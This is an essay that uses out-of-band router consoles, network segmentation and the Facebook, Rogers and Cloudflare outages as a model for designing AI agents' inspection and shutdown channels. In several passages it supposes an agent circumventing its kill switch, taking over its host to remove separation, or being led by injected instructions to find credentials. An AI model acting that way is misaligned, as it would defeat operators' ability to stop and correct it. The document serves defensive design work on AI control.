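# Out-of-band serial consoles as a model for an AI agent's shutdown channel

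## The serial console and the AI agent

Routers and switches, the devices that pass traffic within and between computer networks, usually have a serial console port, a socket that gives an engineer a text interface to the device over a point-to-point cable. The port works without the device's network functions, so it stays usable when the network has failed. Engineers call this access out-of-band because its path does not depend on the device's ordinary traffic. Access that shares the path of that traffic is in-band. Companies that deploy AI agents (language models run in a loop with tools for acting on other systems) now face the related question of whether an operator can inspect, override or stop an agent over a path that the agent's own connections and systems do not touch.

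Operators often need a console because of their own mistakes. *Operational Security Requirements for Large Internet Service Provider (ISP) IP Network Infrastructure* (Jones, 2004) describes an engineer who has accidentally disabled routing on the only gateway router of an unstaffed remote data centre. The engineer can no longer log in over the network, because that connection ran through the router, but can still dial into a modem on the router's console port and type the few commands that turn routing back on. Jones uses the example only to argue that the router should offer a plain command line, since a graphical interface would redraw very slowly over a modem.

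### Three planes of a router

The lockout follows from the way a router divides its work among three planes. The data plane, or forwarding plane, moves other people's traffic. It takes in a packet on one interface, looks up the next hop towards its destination and sends the packet out through another interface. The control plane runs routing protocols, through which neighbouring routers exchange information about which destinations they can reach, and writes the results into the tables that the data plane uses for that lookup. The management plane serves the router's owner. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the functions that monitor, configure and maintain network devices.

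The hardware usually follows roughly the same division. Forwarding runs in dedicated chips that can handle very high packet rates, while routing and management run as software on a general-purpose processor. *Protecting the Router Control Plane* (Dugal, Pignataro and Dunn, 2011) points out that a flood of traffic can overwhelm this processor much more easily than the forwarding chips. The terminology is less settled. Dugal and colleagues put management functions inside the control plane, while Jones counts routing as a form of management.

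None of this gives the owner a separate way into the device. *Management, Control, and Data Planes in Network Devices and Systems* (2013), a tutorial on the networking blog ipSpace, describes how a router handles the packets of an SSH session, the usual encrypted remote login. In most routers, they arrive at the data plane like all other packets, and the data plane passes them to the processor because they are addressed to the router itself. A remote login is therefore used for management but travels through the data plane. It also depends on the control plane, since the packets need a route to the router and the replies need a route back. When the engineer in Jones's story disabled routing, this also cut off the remote login needed to re-enable it.

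Some devices have a second network port for management only, and on some of these the port connects directly to the processor, bypassing the forwarding chips. The port then no longer depends on those chips, but, as Jones warns, it still needs a working operating system, working IP software and a correct configuration.

### The cable and the console server

A serial console usually follows RS-232, a hardware standard for links that send one bit at a time down a wire. *Operational Security Requirements* (Jones, 2003), an earlier draft of the 2004 document, called for only three wires: one to transmit data, one to receive it, and a signal ground that gives both ends a common reference voltage. The draft's default was the common setting 9600 8N1, which means 9,600 bits per second, with eight data bits per character, no parity bit (an extra bit for catching errors) and one stop bit to mark the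 character's end. A start bit comes before each character, so each character takes ten bits and the line carries at most 960 characters a second. A full screen of 80 by 24 characters takes two seconds, which is fast enough for someone typing a dozen commands.

The two ends of a serial line have to agree on very little besides speed and framing. Cisco, the network equipment maker, warns that if the engineer's terminal program has the wrong settings, a router may show garbage, ignore keystrokes and appear to have crashed. The engineer can fix this by trying other speeds, and Cisco lists seven besides the usual 9,600 bits per second, from 1,200 to 115,200. Jones remarked in the draft that it is easier to search the possible speeds of a serial line than the possible IP addresses of a router. The older version of the protocol alone has about 4.3 billion addresses.

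Once the settings match, the engineer presses Return a few times and the router displays a prompt. The technical publisher O'Reilly explains that the keystroke starts a command-line session, which is a process on the router. The cable therefore bypasses the network but still depends on some of the router's software.

Serial cables are short, and large operators keep equipment in many buildings where nobody works, so they use a console server (also called a terminal server), a box with many serial ports that connect to the console ports of many devices. Cisco explained in a 2008 configuration guide that this gives engineers one point of access to all the consoles and replaces the modem on every device with a single modem on the server. Cisco's more recent *Out of band best practices* recommends a dedicated console server at each site, with a port for every managed device. It also recommends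 that engineers try in-band access first, then the management port, and the console last.

This convenience makes the port less secure. Using a bare console port requires standing in front of the machine, but anyone who can get into a console server can use the ports connected to it. Jones gives the example of a password-recovery routine that works only over the serial port. If that port is connected to a console server, the routine might let a remote attacker reconfigure the whole router.

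### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has no casing to put a socket in. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with. An operator needs a slightly finer breakdown:

- The *model* is the language model itself. It takes in text and produces text.
- The *harness* is the program that runs the loop. It passes the task and the history so far to the model, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.
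- The *host* is the physical or virtual machine on which the harness runs.
- The *tools* are whatever the harness can call on the model's behalf, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system.
- The *credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems to those tools.

These parts may sit together on one machine or far apart. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes both layouts. At first the harness, the session log and the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the model's code runs) shared a single container, a packaged environment for running software. The container also held credentials, so an attacker who had slipped instructions into the text the model was reading could find them just by getting the model to look around its own environment. Anthropic then separated the parts. The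 harness now runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, the log has its own storage, and the credentials for custom tools stay in a vault, from which a proxy fetches them when a call needs them. Some systems also start sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

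The mildest thing an operator might want to do to an AI agent is inspect it, by reading its log and watching its tool calls as they happen. A stronger step is to override it, by refusing a particular action or substituting another. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls for mandatory human approval at decision steps, and for the designers or operators, not the agent, to determine which steps those are.

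Pausing halts the work but keeps its state. In OpenAI's emergency procedure, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping ends the work, and the operator has to choose how much of it to end. Axios also describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

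Restoring can mean recovering the agent or undoing what it did to other systems. Anthropic recovers an agent after its harness crashes by having a new harness read the session log and resume from the last event. Undoing the agent's actions is harder, because an operator can't reverse a payment or an email as easily as a changed setting. The joint guidance recommends both rollback to known-good agent behaviour and reversibility after a task.

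The control channel is the whole route by which an operator does any of these things. It includes the component that finally enforces the order, such as an operating system, a gateway or a power switch.

### The argument from analogy

The case for modelling that channel on the serial console rests on three premises:

1. A separate path survives the failure of the ordinary one.
2. What a device cannot reach, it cannot disable.
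3. An operator can give an AI agent such a path.

If all three hold, an operator can keep a control channel that works regardless of what happens on the agent's ordinary connections, including anything the agent does there. The rest of the text examines whether they hold.

The first premise is about accidents. The example of Jones's engineer supports it, but only because the telephone line to the modem did not depend on the broken router. The second premise is about opposition, and its older precedent comes from industry. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, a 2025 paper that proposes a benchmark for kill switches, traces the idea to emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. It argues that in each of these, the ability to halt a process lies in the surroundings of the process and not in the process itself. Routers do not try to disable their console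 ports, so decades of good experience with consoles provide little evidence about this premise.

Writers on agents often take the third premise for granted. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* places the switch in "a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop" (a network engineer would more likely call it a management plane) and concludes that the agent therefore cannot override it. But the article also calls the switch an integral part of the agent's software design. Both descriptions could be true of one product, though the article would then need to specify whether the switch is separate from the model, the harness, or the host on which both may run. Axios is more doubtful, reporting that companies could turn off individual servers, but that very capable systems run across many computers and have "no single plug to pull".

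### Repair and shutdown

The analogy also combines two purposes, because a console exists mainly to repair a device, while most discussion of agents concerns stopping them. Cisco's guidance justifies out-of-band networks on the grounds that engineers can diagnose and fix faults remotely, which saves field visits and repair time. OpenAI's stated goal, according to Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A Berkeley risk-management profile for agents, reviewed in Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep the agent from circumventing either.

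Repair requires more of a channel than stopping does. An engineer who repairs a router has to read its state, change a setting and check the result, which is why Jones requires that the console allow complete configuration and management. All of that goes through the router's command-line process, so part of the router's software must still work and report the router's state correctly. A stop order carries only one bit of information and can work without the target's software. Pulling the power cable stops a router whose command line has frozen, though it repairs nothing. The serial console is therefore a rather poor model for the most forceful kind of stop, but a much better one for inspection, override and restoration.

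Agents need those things too. When Anthropic still ran each agent in a single container, its engineers could diagnose a stuck session only from a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, they had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held users' data, so in practice they could not debug it. This was an ordinary console problem, and a kill switch would not have solved it.

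It is practical to put repair and emergency shutdown on the same channel because engineers who use it for repairs will notice when it breaks. An operator may never use a separate emergency stop, and can go on believing it works long after a change elsewhere has disabled it. Even for consoles, Cisco recommends regularly testing every port, by script if possible, and rehearsing a failover of the management network at least once a year.

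## What makes a management channel out-of-band

Published definitions of out-of-band management disagree about what the channel has to be separate from. Jones requires channels and interfaces separate from those that carry customer data, so a serial console and a network port on a dedicated management network both qualify. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, a 2021 internet standard by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, instead describes an out-of-band network as one that gives access to the main network whatever the state of that network's configuration. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) has the broadest definition, which includes even an encrypted tunnel over the same cables as ordinary traffic.

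A list of dependencies gives a more exact definition. Let M be the set of components that the management channel needs to work, and T the set that ordinary traffic needs. The channel is out-of-band with respect to a component if that component is in T but not in M, so that its failure stops the traffic but not the channel. Separation is a matter of degree, which depends on how many components are in both sets (M ∩ T). There is nearly always at least one, because a router's console port and its forwarding chips at least share a power source. A spare can take a component out of M. For example, Cisco recommends two power supplies on separate circuits for every management router, so that the router keeps running if one circuit fails.

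Attacks require a longer list, because an attacker can also use components the channel doesn't need. Engineers can still reach a router when the log server on the management network is broken, but an intruder who controls that server is already inside the network. For an AI agent, T includes the model, the harness, the host, the network connection and the credentials. The possible ways in include everything the agent's tools can reach.

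### The console requirements

Jones wrote for router vendors in 2004 and did not consider AI agents, but most of the reasoning carries over.

The console must allow complete management without the forwarding plane or the IP control plane. Jones wants it to work when the network is down, an engineer has misconfigured the interfaces, the IP software or the operating system has stopped working, or a newly discovered exploit has made the IP software too dangerous to use. An agent's control channel would likewise have to work when the model produces nonsense, the harness hangs or the host loses its network connection. A stop flag that the harness checks between tool calls fails this requirement, because a harness stuck in a tool call never reaches the check. Killing the harness through the host's operating system works better, though the operator still needs a way to log in to the host. The exploit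 case has a parallel when someone plants instructions in the web pages that an agent reads. The operator should then be able to cut off all of the agent's inputs and still control it.

The console must also have a published method for restoring its default communication settings that works for someone who doesn't know the current ones, because guessing wastes time in a crisis. Jones suggests a break signal, in which the sender holds the line in one state for longer than a whole character takes, so that the device can recognise it even if the two ends are set to different speeds. For an agent, the corresponding settings include process numbers, session names, access tokens and the list of running sub-agents, all of which can change while the agent works. An operator who has to look up the current process number before stopping the process has the problem Jones wanted to avoid. A stop order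 for everything on one host or under one account needs no such lookup.

Jones also rules out requiring proprietary devices, protocol extensions or special client software. A "dumb" terminal, which only displays characters and sends keystrokes, has to be enough, because each extra demand on the engineer's equipment makes the console less likely to work quickly. This requirement concerns the operator's end of the channel. If operators can stop an agent only through a vendor's web dashboard, the channel depends on a browser, the vendor's website and probably a cloud provider, and the agent may be running in the same cloud. A documented command that works from any ordinary terminal has fewer dependencies.

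The login requirement is only a "should". Large networks usually check passwords on a central server, and a router that has lost its network cannot contact that server. Jones therefore wants the console to offer a login that needs neither working IP nor any outside service, such as an account stored on the device itself. This fallback is also less secure. A device that fails open accepts the local account when the server doesn't answer, while one that fails closed admits nobody until the server returns, which may be after the outage that the engineers needed to fix. Jones leaves the choice to local policy and allows a compromise in which the fallback stays disabled until the device detects that the server has failed, although everyone is locked out if the device misses the failure.

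Many providers have chosen to fail open. Kaeo (2007), in *Current Operational Security Practices in Internet Service Provider Environments*, found that large providers often kept a single local account for emergencies, usually with the highest privileges and in most cases with the same password on every device. Very few people knew the password, and the providers changed it every two or three months, and immediately when one of those people left. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with partner agencies in December 2024, is stricter. It recommends using local accounts only in emergencies and changing the password after each use. An attacker may be able to trigger the fallback by cutting a device off from its login server, so the local password has to be strong enough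 to protect the device on its own.

Suppose operators sign in to an agent's control channel through the company's single sign-on service, and the agent takes that service down by mistake. If the channel fails closed, nobody can stop the agent. But the channel can fail open for only some orders. A false stop usually loses some work, while a false override could give an intruder control of the agent. It would make sense for an emergency credential to permit only pausing and stopping, and for all other orders to wait until the login service returns. The agent's tools must have no access to that credential.

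Finally, a device with a separate management port must not forward traffic between that port and its other ports. Otherwise, management traffic could leak to customers, or outside traffic could get in. Separate forwarding tables that do not pass routes to each other meet Jones's requirement. The rule is harder to write for an agent, which can connect two networks without forwarding packets. If one of its tools can call the cloud provider's management interface, or log in to the machine from which operators administer their systems, the agent can act on the management side directly. A rule for agents would therefore have to cover tools and credentials as well as network routes.

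### Physical and virtual segmentation

In-band management is cheap because it needs no extra ports or lines. Jones lists its drawbacks, including that a saturated customer line can make a device unmanageable and that attackers can address the device directly. Giving management traffic priority helps only up to a point. Jones imagines a provider with a million broadband customers and a worm that uses many of their computers to flood the network. A router can process its own management packets first, but those packets may still fail to cross a saturated link.

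The NSA considers physical segmentation the most secure way to separate management traffic. Every device has a dedicated port on a network that carries only management traffic, and administrators' workstations connect only to that network. This design requires additional network devices, cabling and servers. To save money, Cisco suggests reusing retired production equipment that still has a support contract. For critical devices, the NSA recommends serial connections or console switches, which keep a compromised device from reaching others on the management network.

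With virtual segmentation, management traffic and ordinary traffic share the same physical links, and software keeps them apart. A virtual local area network (VLAN) does this by tagging traffic with the number of the network it belongs to. Virtual routing and forwarding (VRF) gives one router several separate routing tables. These methods cost less to build and maintain, but the NSA rates them as less secure, because devices on the operational network may capture management traffic, or management traffic may cross the operational network by accident. The NSA recommends strong encryption to limit the damage, but even encrypted management traffic stops when the shared link fails.

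The NSA also says that designers of virtual segmentation often separate the traffic but overlook the flaw of letting both networks use the same login and logging servers. An intruder on the operational network can break into the shared login server and from there enter the management network, for instance by using a stolen password hash (the scrambled form in which a system stores a password) in place of the password. An agent platform would have the same flaw if the agent and its operators authenticated through the same service.

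There are also designs between these two. DISA's *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, describes five out-of-band designs and then in-band management, roughly in order of how much they share:

| Design | Only for management | Shared with production |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated infrastructure | Local switch, gateway router, long-distance links | The managed device |
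| Virtual backbone | Local switch, gateway router | Long-distance links, which an encrypted tunnel crosses |
| Shared gateway, dedicated backbone | Local switch, long-distance links | Gateway router, with separate routing for each network |
| Shared gateway, virtual backbone | Local switch | Gateway router and long-distance links |
| Shared local network | Routing tables and VLANs | Switches, routers and cables |
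| In-band | Address range of the management systems | The whole path, including the device's interface |

DISA classifies management as in-band when it uses the same network interface on the managed device as production traffic. An engineer worried about cut cables would classify the designs differently, since a cut can stop management in either of the last two. Even the first design may run over a shared network, because DISA accepts a carrier's virtual private network service as a dedicated link, and such a service is a partition of the carrier's own shared network. Cisco discourages using these services for management traffic because of security and complexity concerns.

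Official advice for telecommunications companies has since moved towards physical separation. CISA and its partners, including the NSA, wrote their 2024 guide after hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had broken into major telecommunications providers. The guide calls for a management network that is physically separate from the operational data network, and treats VLANs as an additional layer of separation. It also advises operators to prevent management connections between devices, so that an intruder who takes over one router cannot use the management network to reach the next. The same rule would matter to a company with hundreds of agent hosts on one control network. The guide lists the NSA's 2020 document as a resource, but doesn't offer virtual segmentation as a cheaper alternative.

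### The autonomic control plane

Many operators cannot afford a second physical network, including smaller providers, most enterprises and those running typical networks of connected sensors and appliances (Eckert and Behringer, 2018, *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity*). In-band management leaves these operators with the circular dependency that locked out Jones's engineer. They have to set up a new network in rings, outwards from the operations centre. Before each later change, they must check that it won't cut off the devices further out. This dependency hampered repairs in at least one large outage, when the management tools relied on the paths that engineers had just disabled.

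The autonomic control plane is an attempt to remove the dependency without laying more cable. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, standardised it, and Eckert and colleagues describe it as a "virtual out-of-band network". Each device builds its own part:

1. The device starts with a certificate that proves its membership of the network and contains its address on the control plane.
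2. It creates a virtual router inside itself, with its own forwarding table, and assigns the address to it.
3. It looks for neighbours on all its physical interfaces, using link-local addresses, which devices generate for themselves and which work only across a single link.
4. It sets up an encrypted tunnel to each neighbour after checking the neighbour's certificate.
5. It attaches the tunnels to the virtual router and runs a small routing protocol over them, so that devices can also reach each other across several links.

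None of these steps appears in the device's configuration, so a wrong routing or firewall rule for ordinary traffic doesn't affect them. Cabling mistakes don't either, as long as some physical path remains.

Shutting down an interface, a very common command, can still break the control plane, because on many routers it also turns off the physical link and therefore the tunnel. Eckert and colleagues recommend splitting the command into "admin down", which would block ordinary traffic but keep the link running for the control plane, and "physical down", which would turn the link off. The router could also apply a check they summarise as "do not disconnect yourself", refusing a physical shutdown when the order arrives over the interface to be shut down.

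Other weaknesses are harder to remove. When two parts of the control plane connect across an ordinary network, they depend on that network's routing and addresses. The control plane may also be slow, because its forwarding often doesn't use the router's fast hardware. Eckert and Behringer concede that an in-band design "can never fully achieve the same level of separation" as a second network. The design removes most of the configuration from the set M above, but leaves the cables, the processor and the operating system in it.

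This is probably closer to what most agent operators can build than a serial cable is. A rented virtual machine has no second cable, but the operator can deny both the agent and the people who configure its tasks access to the control channel's settings. The self-disconnection check would also be useful there, because the platform could refuse any change to an agent's network rules or permissions that would cut off the operator's access. These measures work better against mistakes than against an agent that takes over its host, because whoever controls the host's operating system can remove any separation it enforces.

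### Borderline cases

A management Ethernet port is out-of-band by Jones's definition if it connects to a dedicated management network. It keeps working when customer traffic saturates the other ports, but not when the device's IP software crashes, so it is out-of-band relative to the production network but in-band relative to the device's software. This fits Jones's requirements, which make the console compulsory and the management port optional. The equivalent for an agent is a separate control port served by the harness, which would keep working when the network is congested but not when the harness hangs.

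If a console server sits behind the production VPN, only its serial cables are out-of-band. When the production network fails, engineers cannot reach the console server, even though its cables still work. The providers in Kaeo's survey kept dial-in access as a backup for when the network was unavailable. Access also depends on the VPN's login. Cisco recommends connecting that login to a central directory of user accounts, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, while CISA warns against linking the login server for network devices to the company's main identity store. An operator could follow both by running a second directory just for engineers. With a single directory, one failure could lock engineers out of both the VPN and the devices, and a local account on a router wouldn't help anyone who couldn't get through the VPN.

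A separate VLAN on shared fibre is out-of-band only in its addressing and routing. It has its own addresses, and a routing mistake on the production side need not affect it. But a cut fibre or a failed switch stops both networks, and a flood of production traffic may do so too if the switches reserve no capacity for management. An engineer can also accidentally join the two networks by assigning a switch port to the wrong VLAN. The NSA and DISA would both accept this arrangement as a form of out-of-band management, but it doesn't meet CISA's call for physical separation.

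A cellular modem can depend on the same fibre as the production network. Cisco suggests LTE or 5G for cell sites that lack a second fibre route, and as a way to reach large sites after a catastrophic failure. But the radio link only goes as far as the mast, and the carrier then has to get the traffic from the mast to the rest of its network. If the carrier rents capacity in the fibre that serves the operator's site, a single cut can disconnect both the production network and the modem. The risk is probably highest at sites with a single fibre route, because the nearest masts may depend on that route too. Cisco's general rule that no two management circuits should share a point of failure would exclude such a modem, but the operator can apply the rule only if it knows about the shared fibre. The operator's own records just show contracts with two different companies, so it would have to ask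 the carrier for the physical route, and keep asking, since the carrier may later move the circuit. A company that runs its agents in one cloud and their stop service in another has to ask the second provider much the same thing.

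## How separate channels fail together

The analogy between a serial console and an AI agent's shutdown channel assumes that a separate path keeps working when the ordinary one fails. It may not if the two paths share a component, such as a fibre that carries both a cellular modem's traffic and the production network. This problem has prolonged some very large outages. Facebook's out-of-band access to its data centres in 2021, and the management network at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, in 2022, both failed along with the networks that engineers needed to repair.

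### Facebook, 4 October 2021

A private backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fibre links Facebook's data centres. The largest buildings store the data and do the heavy computing, while smaller facilities connect the backbone to the rest of the internet. Facebook described the outage the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, a command intended to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the whole backbone.
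2. An audit tool checks such commands and should have blocked this one, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. The data centres lost their connections to each other and to the internet.
4. The smaller facilities also run Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into numeric addresses. These servers announce routes to themselves through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and they withdraw the routes if they cannot reach the data centres. With the backbone gone, they all did so. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them.
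5. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the usual network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Their out-of-band access was down too.
6. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access, so this took extra time.
7. The engineers restored the backbone and then brought services back gradually. Individual data centres were drawing tens of megawatts less than usual, and a sudden return to full load could have caused new failures.

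*What Caused the Facebook Outage?* (Communications of the ACM) reports that the outage started at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, and *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts its length at about six hours. Facebook did not say why the out-of-band access failed. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman replied that the company had nothing to add to its post. The outage is good evidence that an out-of-band network can be down at the same time as the main one, but it doesn't show other operators which component to check.

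The withdrawal rule in step 4 made sense for any single site. If one DNS server loses contact with the data centres, the fault is probably in its own connection, and users are better off with another server. But every site applied the same rule to the same backbone, so having many sites didn't help. A company could easily repeat this mistake with an agent's stop service by running several copies that all shut down when they lose contact with the same central database.

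When every remote path has failed, the last resort is to work on the router in person, and Facebook had deliberately made that difficult. Its engineers conceded that the security measures against intruders had slowed them down, but still thought the tradeoff worthwhile because they expected such outages to be rare. For years, the company had also run drills that took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. The drills helped with the restart, but none had simulated losing the whole backbone.

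### Rogers, 8 July 2022

The Rogers outage is better documented because the Canadian telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an outside review. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) traces it to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., Rogers staff deleted a filter from the configuration of the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core of the network. Without the filter, these routers sent the core routers more routes than their memory could hold. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed networks over the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services.

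The management network also ran over that core, so remote employees could not access it when the core failed. The network operations centre had no backup link from another provider. Staff reached the centre about two hours after the outage began. Technicians then had to travel to other sites to access the routers physically.

Many of the people Rogers needed were hard to reach because their phones and home internet connections were on the Rogers network. Rogers' *Response to RFIs* (2022), filed two weeks after the outage, describes how employees talked to each other in the early hours by switching to SIM cards from rival carriers, under an exchange agreement dating from 2015. Xona Partners found that there were too few of these cards. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers had to send more to remote sites by hand. At first, the agreement helped only the people who already had a card.

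Rogers staff took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had lost access to the failed routers and could not at first read their error logs. Rogers had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to know which one to reverse. Technicians concentrated on the core routers that had crashed instead of the distribution routers that had flooded them. Xona Partners blames both the lost access and the multiple changes for this misdiagnosis but doesn't estimate how much of the delay each caused, so nobody can say how much a working management network would have shortened the search. Meanwhile, Rogers could not rule out an attack, and at 6 a.m. its technology chief warned its two main competitors, Bell and TELUS, to watch for one.

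After the outage, Rogers built a physically and logically separate management network, with its own core, distribution and access layers. At some locations, links from other providers now reach the console equipment connected to the routers. This is close to the design CISA recommends. Rogers also installed internet connections from other companies at the operations centre and other important sites, and gave spare SIM cards to everyone on its incident and crisis teams. Xona Partners judged the changes satisfactory but suggested adding satellite links. It also wanted more demanding drills, because those Rogers held before the outage had not exposed the missing backup link or the problem with the phones.

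The later filings are less informative. In July 2025, Rogers told the regulator that it had carried out everything Xona Partners recommended. In *Telecom*, a letter from the regulator's staff, Baggley (2025) acknowledged the progress and asked for another report on the core network, where work was to continue in 2026. The public case file, CRTC's *General Information*, lists Rogers's reply of 10 July 2026, which repeats that the measures continue to work. These are the company's own assurances, and a management network can only be shown to work as intended when the production network is down.

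### Cloudflare and Heroku, 2025

In some more recent outages, engineers lost access because login systems and internal tools failed. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, also uses its own products to protect its internal systems. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed the software that most of its traffic passes through. Access, a Cloudflare product that checks people's identity before letting them into an application, depended on that software, so most new logins failed (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). People who had already signed in were unaffected. Prince also reports that most customers who needed to log in to the dashboard to change their settings could not, because its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

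Cloudflare had another, shorter outage on 5 December. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company admitted that in both outages its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies, like the one that locked out Jones's engineer, had slowed the repair. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that only a handful of people had previously had emergency access, and that it had opened few tools. The company had since audited the tools that engineers need to observe, debug and change its systems, and built backup authorisation for 18 important services. More than 200 staff practised using the backup system on 7 April 2026.

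Cloudflare hosts its public status page entirely on other companies' infrastructure so that the page will stay up when Cloudflare's own systems fail. During the November outage, the page went down too, for an unrelated reason. Some of the engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both systems, which helped send the investigation in the wrong direction.

Heroku, a platform that runs other companies' applications, hosted its status page on the same infrastructure the page reported on. On 10 June 2025, an automatic update that should have been disabled restarted the network service on Heroku's machines, and an old script failed to restore their network routes. According to Heroku (2025), its internal tools ran on the same machines, so its engineers lost much of what they needed to respond. The problems began at 06:00 UTC. At 11:54 the team discovered that the routes were missing,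 but it didn't find a way to post updates until 13:58, when it used an account on X. Full recovery took almost 24 hours.

### Independence and the beta factor

Two channels fail independently if the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. Equivalently, learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has. The second definition is more useful here because engineers mostly use a management channel when they already know the production network is down.

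Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for cases in which one event disables several components. One standard way to model it is the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on whether different checks on an agent's actions fail independently, mentions among the usual treatments. Assume two similar channels, each of which fails with probability q. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that disable both channels at once, and the rest from causes that affect only one of them. A shared cause then occurs with probability βq. Each channel also fails on its own with probability (1−β)q, and the probability that both happen to do so is the square of this. Adding the two gives

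P(both fail) = βq + ((1−β)q)²

(The sum ignores a tiny overlap, in which a shared cause and two separate failures occur together.)

Let q = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the coincidences contribute 0.009² = 0.000081, for a total of about 0.00108. If the channels were independent, the answer would be 0.01² = 0.0001. So a shared cause behind only a tenth of each channel's failures makes a double failure almost 11 times as likely. The table shows how this changes with β, if q is the share of time for which a channel is down:

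| β | Probability that both are down | Time per year | Chance that the second is down when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 53 minutes | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.7 hours | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 9.5 hours | 10.8% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 88 hours | 100% |

Even at β = 0.01, shared causes double the risk that both channels fail. They also limit what an operator gains by adding channels. At β = 0.1, adding a third channel exposed to the same shared cause lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas three independent channels would all fail with a probability of one in a million. Keeping two channels and halving β to 0.05 lowers the probability to 0.00059. An operator who can afford only one improvement should therefore usually remove a shared dependency.

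Under this model, the mistake Cloudflare's engineers made also looks fairly reasonable. With β = 0.1, about 93% of double failures have a shared cause, so it is sensible to look for one when two supposedly separate systems go down together, although the failures at Cloudflare had separate causes.

In practice, nobody knows β for a particular pair of channels. The outages above show that shared causes are a real problem but not how common they are, because outages in which the management network worked tend to be short and attract little attention. Public investigations are also rare. After a run of large American outages in November 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the federal board for reviewing major cyber incidents had no members, which left the affected institutions largely to investigate themselves.

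An average can also mislead. Rogers's management network depended on the core, so when the core failed completely, the last column of the table was effectively 100%, however well the two had coped with smaller faults. Some outages also have no single cause. *Microsoft outage* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed its November 2026 outage to an old bug, faulty internal connections and a shortage of server capacity, and that executives said each might have been easy to resolve alone. Finally, the model treats failures as random, which they would not be if an agent caused them on purpose.

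Two channels can fail together even if they share no component. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found many shared failures. In another study cited there, by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among independent programs would have.

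If a company asks the same coding model to write both an agent's harness and the service that stops it, the two programs could mishandle the same unusual input even if they run in different buildings. Using a different model for each would probably help somewhat, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. It would help more to make the stop service so simple that few parts of it are hard to get right.

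### Listing an agent's shared dependencies

An operator who can't measure β can still look for the things that raise it. Cloudflare's audit is a good model because the company started with the work engineers have to do in an emergency and checked what each tool depends on. For an agent, the list of tasks should run from the moment something goes wrong until the operator has confirmed that the agent has stopped. It should include the alert, the phone call and the login as well as the stop command.

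Suppose a company's coding agent runs on a virtual machine in a public cloud, and a monitor posts a warning in the company's chat application. The engineer on call sees it on a phone, opens a laptop, signs in to the cloud provider's website through the company's single sign-on service and shuts down the machine. The engineer needs the chat application, a phone network, an internet connection, DNS, the sign-on service, an account with the cloud provider and the provider's own management system. The agent shares several of these dependencies. It needs DNS to find its model, a token from the sign-on service to open the company's files, and the same cloud account. It may also receive its tasks through the chat application.

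The operator should then trace each item at least one level further down. In November 2025, Cloudflare's dashboard was mostly working, but customers couldn't log in because the login page depended on Turnstile, which depended on the software that had crashed. Some of these dependencies are in suppliers' systems, so the operator will have to ask the suppliers about them.

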